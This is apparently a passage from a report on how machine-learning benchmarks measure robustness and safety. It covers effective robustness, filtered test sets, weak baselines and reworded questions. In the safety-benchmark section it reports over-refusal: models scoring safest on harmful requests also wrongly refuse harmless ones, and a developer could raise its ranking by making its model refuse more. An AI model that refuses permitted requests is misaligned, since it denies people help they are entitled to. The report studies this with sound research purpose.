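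The average ρ of the LAION models over four shifted tests fell from 6.0 points to zero. This result needs some caution because these models were among those used to fit the plane, and fitting pulls their errors towards zero. As a better check, Shi and colleagues downloaded OpenCLIP models, which are public versions of CLIP that had no part in the fit. The gains of those trained on LAION also shrank.

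| ρ of OpenCLIP trained on LAION (points) | ImageNet as the only standard test | Two standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 6.9 | −1.4 |

A smaller ρ changes the explanation for the models' accuracy but not the accuracy itself. OpenCLIP classifies the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch equally well under either baseline, so it is just as useful to a publisher who wants to sort drawings. Under the second baseline, though, its good results are what one would expect from any model that does well on both ImageNet and LAION. A developer who wants the same results should look first at the training data, then at CLIP's method of learning.

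Some gains remained after the change. WiSE-FT, which blends a CLIP model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet, kept 4.7 of its 8.3 points of average ρ when it started from models trained on LAION. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what counts as a blended model's training data. Their method also requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out most commercial systems. In addition, a training set collected from the web may already contain many sketches and artworks, in which case a test made of them is hardly a shift for the model.

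### Tests that leave misleading cues in place

The close fit between standard and shifted accuracy is called "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this fit is a warning sign about the benchmark, though it can look like good news because it implies that developers can improve both by improving one. They are concerned about misleading cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

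Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on such images but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

A benchmark can expose a model that relies on a misleading cue only if the link between the cue and the answer reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the shifted data, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the shift meets their conditions for revealing this reliance. They describe a benchmark as misspecified for this purpose if it still shows accuracy on the line.

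Suppose one classifier recognises cows and camels by shape and is right 85% of the time on every test. Another looks only at the background and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. In the standard test, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, so the background classifier scores 95%. If that share falls to 90% in the shifted test, the background classifier scores 90% and still beats the shape classifier. The ranking is the same on both tests, so it doesn't reveal the shortcut. If the share falls to 70%, the cue is weaker but not reversed, and the shape classifier wins by 15 points. At 20%, the cue has reversed, and the background classifier is wrong four times out of five.

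Salaudeen and colleagues examined the leading data sets for this research and found accuracy on the line in most of them. This makes it harder to interpret the earlier result that interventions hardly raise ρ. If a method stops a model from relying on backgrounds, its benefit can't be seen on photographs whose backgrounds still help. On ImageNetV2, where standard accuracy predicts nearly all the variation in models' scores, a ρ close to zero may be due as much to the test as to the method.

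The objection does not apply if a company's new photographs differ from its old ones in the way that ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet. In that case, accuracy on the line is useful, and the more accurate model is the right choice. But the same result is not good evidence that a model will ignore a chest tube. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers recommend against choosing models by evaluations that do not resemble the intended use.

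A test that shows accuracy on the line overall may still contain many images for which the pattern does not hold. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of such images. In some cases, models with higher standard accuracy did worse on a selected group containing more than half of the shifted test set. Such a search will find some exceptions by chance, but chance would not easily produce groups this large whose images share recognisable features.

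### A robot-control comparison

Models that control robots can also learn to rely on the camera's position instead of the instruction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DILL, a training method for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In one simulated experiment, the training data showed one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. The test swapped the views, which reverses the cue as Salaudeen and colleagues recommend. A model trained without DILL never completed the task it was given, and usually carried out one that the training data had paired with the camera's position. With DILL, the success rate was 58%.

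Kim and colleagues then compared DILL with five other models on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks under disturbance. They used its four visual shifts: a moved camera, different lighting, a different background and image noise. They also trained a control model that had DILL's architecture and its altered training images but learned only to imitate demonstrations.

| Success rate (%) | Undisturbed | Average of four shifts | Points lost | Moved camera |
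|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 43.3 | 52.3 | 1.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 10.4 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 29.8 | 58.1 | 2.2 |
| Control model | 82.0 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 69.1 | 12.5 | 68.4 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 18.0 | 61.2 | 0.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 14.7 | 61.8 | 0.8 |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT score highest without disturbance, but under shift they lose three to four times as many points as DILL and fall behind it. OpenVLA and WorldVLA, which had the lowest scores to begin with, lose even more, at over 60 points each. Among the five outside models, a higher undisturbed score generally goes with a higher score under shift, which is the pattern a baseline describes.

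Five models are too few to fit a proper baseline. A straight line between WorldVLA and NORA, the nearest outside models on either side, gives a rough prediction of about 21% under shift for a model with DILL's undisturbed score. DILL scores 69.1%, so its effective robustness looks large. Comparing DILL with the control model gives an estimated relative robustness of 69.1 − 38.2, or about +31 points. The control's 38.2% is also well above the rough prediction, so the altered images account for part of DILL's lead over the outside models.

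The developers of DILL, the winning method, ran the comparison and chose which models to include. They left out images from the robot's wrist camera so that all models would have the same input, and they also left out LIBERO-Plus's non-visual disturbances. DILL never trained on LIBERO-Plus's disturbed images, but its training included similar changes in viewpoint, appearance and image quality.

Which model ranks higher depends on whether the moved camera is included. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT averages 73.4% on the remaining three shifts and DILL averages 69.4%. A factory with a fixed camera might therefore prefer OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds 93.6% of the time against a new background, compared with 70.0% for DILL. In trials with a real robot, Kim and colleagues also tested cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which DILL had not been trained on. DILL succeeded in 82% of those trials,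 and the model without the method succeeded in 64%. These trials are better evidence that the gain extends beyond the disturbances used in training, but they covered only three tasks.

### Do safety scores track general capability?

Language models have no single standard test like ImageNet. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a substitute from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the scores of 26 chat models so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then calculated the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between the models, called the first principal component. This capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capabilities score.

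Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as safety progress. The results for robustness varied with the kind of test. For the vision tests below, the measure of capability is ImageNet accuracy.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (vision) | 0.98 |
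| ANLI: language questions chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE: language questions with typos and rewording | 0.66 |
| Three kinds of attack on chatbots' safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Calculated pixel changes (vision) | −0.42 |

The original questions used to build AdvGLUE already had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Adding typos and rewording the questions had not made the benchmark measure anything noticeably different. On the attacks, however, more capable models tended to be slightly less safe.

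Coping better with typos is useful even if a model does so only because it is more capable, so an improvement can have value despite a high correlation. The correlation matters when a developer claims credit for a special effort, and when researchers decide what to work on, since a problem that shrinks as models grow needs less separate attention. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, because a test full of random noise would have one too. They also note that early research on image corruption proposed measures that control for capability, but later work drifted away from them.

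A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how it is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When the score gives equal weight to spotting safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is 0.71. When the score counts only the safe records that the model recognises as safe, the correlation is 0.16. For R-Judge's official score, F1, it is 0.76. F1's worse fault is that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

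A model can also score well because it lacks ability. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its main score does not distinguish refusing from trying and failing. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has the best AgentHarm result among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks, but this may be partly because it failed at tasks it attempted. It recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge, and it resisted planted instructions less often than all but one of the other models.

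The correlations also depend on which models are included. The correlation between MMLU and the recognition of safe records was 0.85 with the first nine models but 0.16 with 20. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between the recognition of safe records and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared with 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *Safetywashing* uses a somewhat larger group of 26 chat models, but its exact figures could well have been different with other models, and all of its models are now old.

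*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU went with lower attack success rates (the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved), with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after subtracting the average for each model and each language. General ability therefore does not explain why a model is easier to attack in one language than its overall record would suggest. This analysis cannot show whether more capable models are safer overall, because the subtraction also removes the average differences between models. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models directly and found only a weak link between general capability and the tendency to behave unsafely as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models it tested and among the most prone to unsafe behaviour.

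Even if capability does not explain most of the differences in models' resistance to misuse, safety benchmarks often rank the models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those said to measure the same ability ranked models in similar orders, while those said to measure the same aspect of safety did not. The safety benchmarks are not necessarily bad, since an aspect of safety can have several parts.

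*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate factors were needed to describe them. One factor was how strictly a model refuses. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Models that looked safest on the harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless requests.

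A fair comparison of chatbots' safeguards should control for how often each model refuses harmless requests, much as Taori and colleagues control for standard accuracy. Otherwise, a developer could move up the ranking just by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

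## Experiments that rebuild the test or the baseline

Researchers can also check a ranking by rebuilding the test or the reference model and seeing whether the order of the models survives.

### New images collected by the old recipe

Benjamin Recht and three colleagues rebuilt two image tests in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the study that produced ImageNetV2. Developers had competed on the same test images for almost ten years, and their models might have suited only those images. For the new ImageNet test, the researchers collected photographs from Flickr, where the originals came from, that were uploaded at about the same time. They paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed the named object, and kept 10,000. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, they took 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals.

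Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, as these examples from ImageNet show.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
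| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet lost first place to NASNet, but their new scores are the same when rounded to one decimal place, and each has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The experiment therefore supports the ranking of models that are several points apart, but gives little evidence for the order of models with similar scores.

On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test is roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead on the old test becomes a lead of about 11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier is 1.69. The better and generally later models tended to lose less accuracy. If developers had merely fitted their models to the old images, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could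 not rule out that reuse of the old test had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not change the models' ranking.

Small differences in how the testers chose images had large effects on the scores. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The version described above matched the original images by the share of workers who had selected each picture. A second version used pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test. A third used the ten most often selected pictures in each category, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The gap of about 14 points between the first and third versions is as large as the range of accuracy among all the networks that came after AlexNet. Still, on all three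 versions, a network's accuracy on the original test predicted its accuracy on the new one well.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to the matching step. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one rigged to land on heads every time and one fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that showed ten heads, those coins look just like the rigged ones but will show fewer heads in the next ten flips. Recht and colleagues had estimated each picture's selection rate from about ten workers, so some of the harder Flickr pictures got into the test because their estimated rates were too high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the average selection rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for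 this, about 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. The mistake had given every model harder pictures, which lowered the scores but barely changed the models' ranking.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how an order can survive like this, although they do not present it as the true explanation. Each model has a skill *s* and each image a difficulty *d*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

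accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

μ and σ are the same for all models, so the more skilled model has the higher accuracy however hard the test is. This assumes that each image is equally difficult for every model, which is plausible for new photographs of the same kind. It is less plausible for robustness in general, since blurred pictures will be easier for a network trained on them than for other models.

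### Hardt's case for trusting rankings over scores

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes from such experiments that scores do not carry over from one data set to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Hardt still considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

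ImageNetV2 used the same categories and source as ImageNet, and the models had all trained on ImageNet, so their stable ranking was perhaps to be expected. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed much more in *ImageNot*, a data set with ImageNet's dimensions (1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each) but none of its categories. Software chose the pictures from a huge web collection by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine network designs on ImageNot from scratch, giving each the same budget for tuning and training.

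The nine designs came out in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, ranging from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both data sets. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge an earlier study in which networks retrained on smaller and older collections kept their order less consistently. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which reviews the evidence on ImageNet, also finds that rankings are largely stable across data sets and ways of counting correct answers, but notes that finer comparisons depend on the measure.

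ImageNot is weaker evidence about robustness than it may seem, because the networks were trained and tested on ImageNot pictures and so met no distribution shift. The experiment shows that a good design stays good when engineers retrain it for a new task. A hospital that buys a finished classifier and then installs a new scanner has a different problem, because it may have to use the classifier on the new images without retraining it. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks.

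A stable accuracy ranking can mean that the models hardly differ in robustness, because they all lie close to the trend line. On CIFAR-10, for example, Recht and colleagues found that a network trained to withstand attacks landed almost exactly on the line formed by the ordinary networks, so its special training did not help with the new pictures. The ranking is less stable when the shift does separate models, as the comparison of LAION-C with ImageNet-C showed.

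### Equal preparation for language models

Hardt also accepts that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that rankings are hard to combine, a problem Zhang and Hardt had studied. Another is that nobody controls what the models learned beforehand. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the test tasks. This isn't cheating, since the test questions are left out, but it can make one family of models look better than another because it was trained on more of this material.

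Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same practice before each test. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. They trained each model on each benchmark's training questions at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This left 1,464 trained models.

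They measured agreement between two benchmarks by Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55, almost as low as between unrelated tests, to 0.84.

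The method requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and models that outsiders can train, which rules out some commercial ones. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) solves the first problem with a version that needs no separate training data. This version also brings the rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks closer together. *Leaderboard Incentives* adds a theoretical argument for equal preparation. It treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which every developer is content with its strategy given what the others do. Under mild conditions, tuning all models before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

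In robustness tests, however, the extra practice can remove what the tester wants to measure. Suppose a bank wants to know which of two assistants copes better with misspelled requests. If it first trains both on such requests, it will find out which one copes better after training, but its customers will be using the untrained versions. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their method compares models' potential, and that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready for use. Equal practice would suit a bank that plans to train whichever assistant it buys on its own customers' messages.

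### Tests filtered against a particular model

Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce a test's difficulty. Other researchers deliberately make a test harder by removing the items an existing model gets right. This can create a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing items based on scores.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the ImageNet-A test set from photographs that an existing network, ResNet-50, misclassified. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet categories and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a picture if either version got any crop right or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this cut 81,413 pictures to 8,925. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked out 80 clear ones by hand. The finished set has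 7,500 pictures. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, gets about 2% of them right, and the researchers estimate that people get about 90% right.

An invented example shows what filtering does to a comparison. A test has 1,000 photographs, and model F gets 250 of them wrong. The tester keeps only those 250. Every other model's score then depends on how many of F's mistakes it shares:

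filtered accuracy = 1 − (mistakes shared with F ÷ all of F's mistakes)

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 (%) | Mistakes shared with F | Filtered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 75 | 250 | 0 |
| Close relative of F | 75 | 225 | 10 |
| Unrelated model | 75 | 150 | 40 |
| Weaker unrelated model | 70 | 175 | 30 |

The first three models are equally accurate on the full test, but their filtered scores range from 0% to 40%. The weaker model scores higher than both F and its relative only because it makes different mistakes.

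A small reversal of this kind occurred on ImageNet-A. According to *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), ResNet-50 scores 75.8% on ImageNet and its smaller relative ResNet-18 scores 69.5%, yet on ImageNet-A ResNet-50 scores 0.2% and ResNet-18 scores 1.4%. ResNet-50 came out ahead again when the testers combined each network's predictions for several zoomed views of a picture. With one combining method, ResNet-50 scored 16.1% and ResNet-18 scored 11.7%. The filter had selected pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong when they were presented in a particular way, and changing the presentation removed much of that handicap.

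Filtering also explains the bend that Taori and colleagues found in the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A. The filtered test contains only pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Weaker networks get nearly all of these wrong too, so they all score close to zero, while a stronger network gains mainly on these pictures. Ordinary classifiers usually get at most 10% of normal pictures in these 200 categories wrong, so correcting one percentage point of mistakes removes at least a tenth of them and could add about 10 points on a filtered test. This rough estimate is close to the rise of at least 8 points that Taori and colleagues measured for each point of ordinary accuracy. A gap of 16 points on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect a difference of 2 points in ordinary accuracy.

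### The reply that filtering keeps a test hard

Hendrycks and colleagues defend filtering by arguing that ordinary test photographs are too simple. These photographs tend to be clear close-ups, and a model can often guess the object from the background. Removing the pictures that a standard network gets right also removes many that a model could get right by using a misleading cue. DenseNet-121's 2% score supports their argument, since it shows that the pictures expose weaknesses shared by different networks and not just quirks of ResNet-50.

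In language tests, one model's mistakes seem to carry over to other models less reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a case where the language model BERT's errors did not reliably transfer to the weaker GPT-1. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered language tests against 18 models and found that a stronger filtering model made the test harder for the models they evaluated. They also ran smaller experiments on two tests whose questions people had written to fool a particular model. Those questions lowered scores generally, but the targeted model's scores fell disproportionately. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right, since filtering makes questions harder but not equally so for all models.

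*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a prominent example among language models, collected expert questions and rejected those that leading models of the time could already answer. Those models' low scores were partly a result of this selection, so they were not independent evidence of how far the models lagged behind experts.

This kind of filter can also concentrate mistakes in the answer key. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of which have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 76 of the 95 sound questions correctly. The filter removes those 76. Unless the model happens to give one of the wrong reference answers, all five faulty questions stay and make up 5 of the remaining 24, or 21%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.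 The reviewers had chosen questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the share may differ elsewhere in the exam. Faulty answers limit what a high score can mean, because a physicist who answered all 99 questions correctly would be marked wrong on about 16 of them.

A comparison on a filtered test is fairest when neither model, nor a close relative of either, was used to filter it. Two later models from unrelated developers may meet that condition. A new model and the predecessor used as the filter do not, since even an unchanged model can seem to improve when it is retested on questions it got wrong. Suppose a language model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The tester asks each question once and keeps the roughly 50 that the model gets wrong. On a second attempt, the same model will answer about 25 of those correctly, raising its score from 0% to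 about 50%.

Filtering against a varied panel of models spreads the handicap among them, though not necessarily evenly, and may still favour a new model that makes unusual mistakes. Testers can check for this by setting aside a random sample of questions before filtering. If two models swap ranks between the sample and the filtered test, and chance would not explain the swap, the filter may be the reason. But the filtered questions may also measure a different ability, so the swap alone does not prove the filtered test's ranking wrong.

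### Baselines tuned with equal care

A new method can look good because researchers put less effort into the method they compare it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined this problem in domain generalisation, where a model learns from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classifies pictures from a domain it has never seen, such as sketches. Researchers had proposed dozens of special methods for this task. The ordinary alternative, empirical risk minimisation, pools all the training pictures and minimises the average error on them.

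Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented the ordinary method carefully, and on four common data sets it beat the best results they had found in earlier papers.

| Average accuracy on unseen domains (%) | Best earlier result | Ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 |

These figures alone don't show that the special methods are useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 for most data sets, whereas most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18, and the larger network may account for some of the gain. They therefore also compared the ordinary method with eight special ones under the same conditions on seven data sets, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each method and each choice of unseen domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices to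 check that the results weren't due to luck, and trained 45,900 networks in total. The ordinary method again performed as well as the best of the special ones.

The choice of data sets could have contributed to this result, since most leading data sets in this field leave in place the misleading cues that Salaudeen and colleagues warn about. In robot control, however, the 2026 method DILL clearly beat a control model with the same architecture and training images. A specialised method can therefore do much better than a serious baseline, at least when the test includes the kind of shift it was designed for.

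Weak baselines also occur in medicine. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024) re-examined five published studies that used machine learning to predict patients' outcomes or diagnoses. One presented a transformer, a complex neural network, for detecting heart disease. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. On patients from the original clinic, the transformer was right 90% of the time and logistic regression 87%. The data covered only 303 patients, and the published study tested on a tenth of them. If the re-examination did the same, the difference is about one patient.

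The transformer was more accurate at the original clinic, but on patients from other sites it was right 70% of the time and logistic regression 74%. At those sites, logistic regression found more of the sick patients (81% compared with 65%) but recognised fewer of the healthy ones (64% compared with 79%).

Another of the five studies predicted deaths from COVID-19, which occurred in 1.83% of cases. The researchers had designed their own model to handle such rare events but had not adjusted the baselines in the same way. Wolfrath and colleagues trained logistic regression with more weight on the deaths. Given a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 83% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for the published model. The published model still had slightly higher accuracy, at just over 90%, but a program that always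 predicts survival would have reached 98%. In a third study, on deaths after stomach surgery, the complex model kept a small lead on most measures. Wolfrath and colleagues picked the five studies as illustrations, so their results do not show how common weak baselines are.

### What equal treatment requires

Unequal tuning can make one of two identical methods look better. Suppose a method's accuracy across settings is normally distributed, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points. One randomly chosen setting gives 70% on average, while the best of 20 gives about 73.7%. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and one for the baseline can therefore expect the new method to lead by almost 4 points from tuning alone.

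Giving each method the same number of attempts is reasonable, but it can favour simple methods. Twenty attempts may be plenty for a method with two settings but too few for one with six. A fuller comparison would show how each method's best result changes as the number of attempts grows, so readers can see whether the complex method was still improving when its attempts ran out.

The training data must also match, including any distorted copies of the images and any adjustment for rare cases. The computing power must match too, and researchers have to decide what to hold constant. Two methods can use networks of the same size while one takes ten times as long to train. If the question is which method a laboratory should use with a fixed amount of computing power, researchers should use the time the faster method saves to tune it further or train a larger network.

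Access to the test is the hardest condition to check from outside. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to state how they chose their settings, because someone who chooses them by accuracy on the supposedly unseen domain has used information a real user would not have. In one part of their study, they allowed this kind of selection for every method, but limited it to 20 looks at the results and labelled the scores unsuitable for ordinary benchmarking. With unlimited access, a researcher could train on the test domain. Developers who test many private versions before submitting one to a leaderboard have a similar advantage.

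These conditions apply to claims about why one system is more robust than another. A buyer can fairly compare two finished products even if one developer spent more on data or computing, because the buyer will get whatever advantage the money bought. But the comparison is misleading if one product had more access to the test questions, because a lead gained that way will disappear in use.

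## Experiments that repeat, reword or distort the same questions

A tester can also keep the same questions but ask them several times, reword them, or distort them, for example by adding noise to a picture. The tester then compares the model's answers to each question across these conditions, which is called a paired design. This avoids the problem that Recht and colleagues had with ImageNetV2, whose new photographs turned out slightly harder than the originals.

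### Two models that both score 80%

Suppose two models each answer 80% of 100 questions correctly. One fails the same 20 questions every time, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing any question on any try. Their scores on a single run look the same, but asking each question five times reveals the difference.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try, on average | 80% | 80% |
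| Right on all five tries | 80% | 33% |
| Right on at least one of five tries | 80% | 99.97% |
| Consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues measure it | 1 | 0.36 |

The 33% is 0.8⁵, the chance of five successes in a row when each has an independent 80% chance. A company that lets a model process invoices overnight unchecked would want the steady model, and could have its staff handle the 20 kinds of invoice that model fails on. A programmer who can test each answer and ask again would do better with the erratic model. So would an attacker, who needs only one success in many tries.

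Some of the steady model's failures may be mistakes in the answer key, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks like one that the model fails every time. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that such errors are widespread in benchmarks and hide real failures. The key is therefore worth checking for any question that every model fails on every try.

Pairing also shows how many answers changed in each direction. If spelling mistakes lower a model's correct answers from 80 to 76, the model may have lost four questions, or it may have lost 14 and gained ten. Saxena and colleagues found that image damage lowered Molmo2-8B's score by about 2 points on average, but this is a net figure, so more answers may have changed than the drop suggests.

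But answers can change even if the tester changes nothing. Two runs of the erratic model on identical questions would disagree on about 32% of them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A count of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of the effect of rewording unless the tester also knows how many answers change when the same questions are repeated.

### Rewording compared with asking again

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the language models GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. They used 150 factual questions from SimpleQA, 102 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times.

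In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rate was 6.6% with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so there were few correct answers that rewording could change.

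A tester who repeats one wording overestimates a model's consistency. Faghih and colleagues compared five tries at one wording with one try at each of five wordings. Using five wordings lowered the chance that all five answers were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, and raised the chance that at least one was correct by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

The result depends on the rewordings keeping the original meaning. If a rewording changes the question, a sensible answer to it may count as a failure. GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the rewordings, varying sentence structure and tone, and other models filtered out those they classified as different in meaning. Human reviewers agreed with this automatic check on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs of original and reworded questions they examined. A few faulty pairs could not produce a difference as large as Qwen-3 8B's, but they might affect the smallest differences.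 It is less certain how well the rewordings represent questions from real users, who also make typing errors and leave things out.

Some variation remains even when a model always picks the most probable next word, which should in principle give the same answer every time. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with this setting, 1.2% to 2.3% of the answers to the reworded problems switched between right and wrong, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable.

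### Which close competitors change places

The larger part of the study covers up to 21 models on six benchmarks, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. The table gives the median model's result on five of these benchmarks. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

| Questions answered correctly (%) | Benchmark's own wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
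|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 |

The figures in the middle column would fall further with more wordings, because each extra wording gives a model another chance to fail. They can be compared between models that received the same wordings, but not between studies that used different numbers of wordings.

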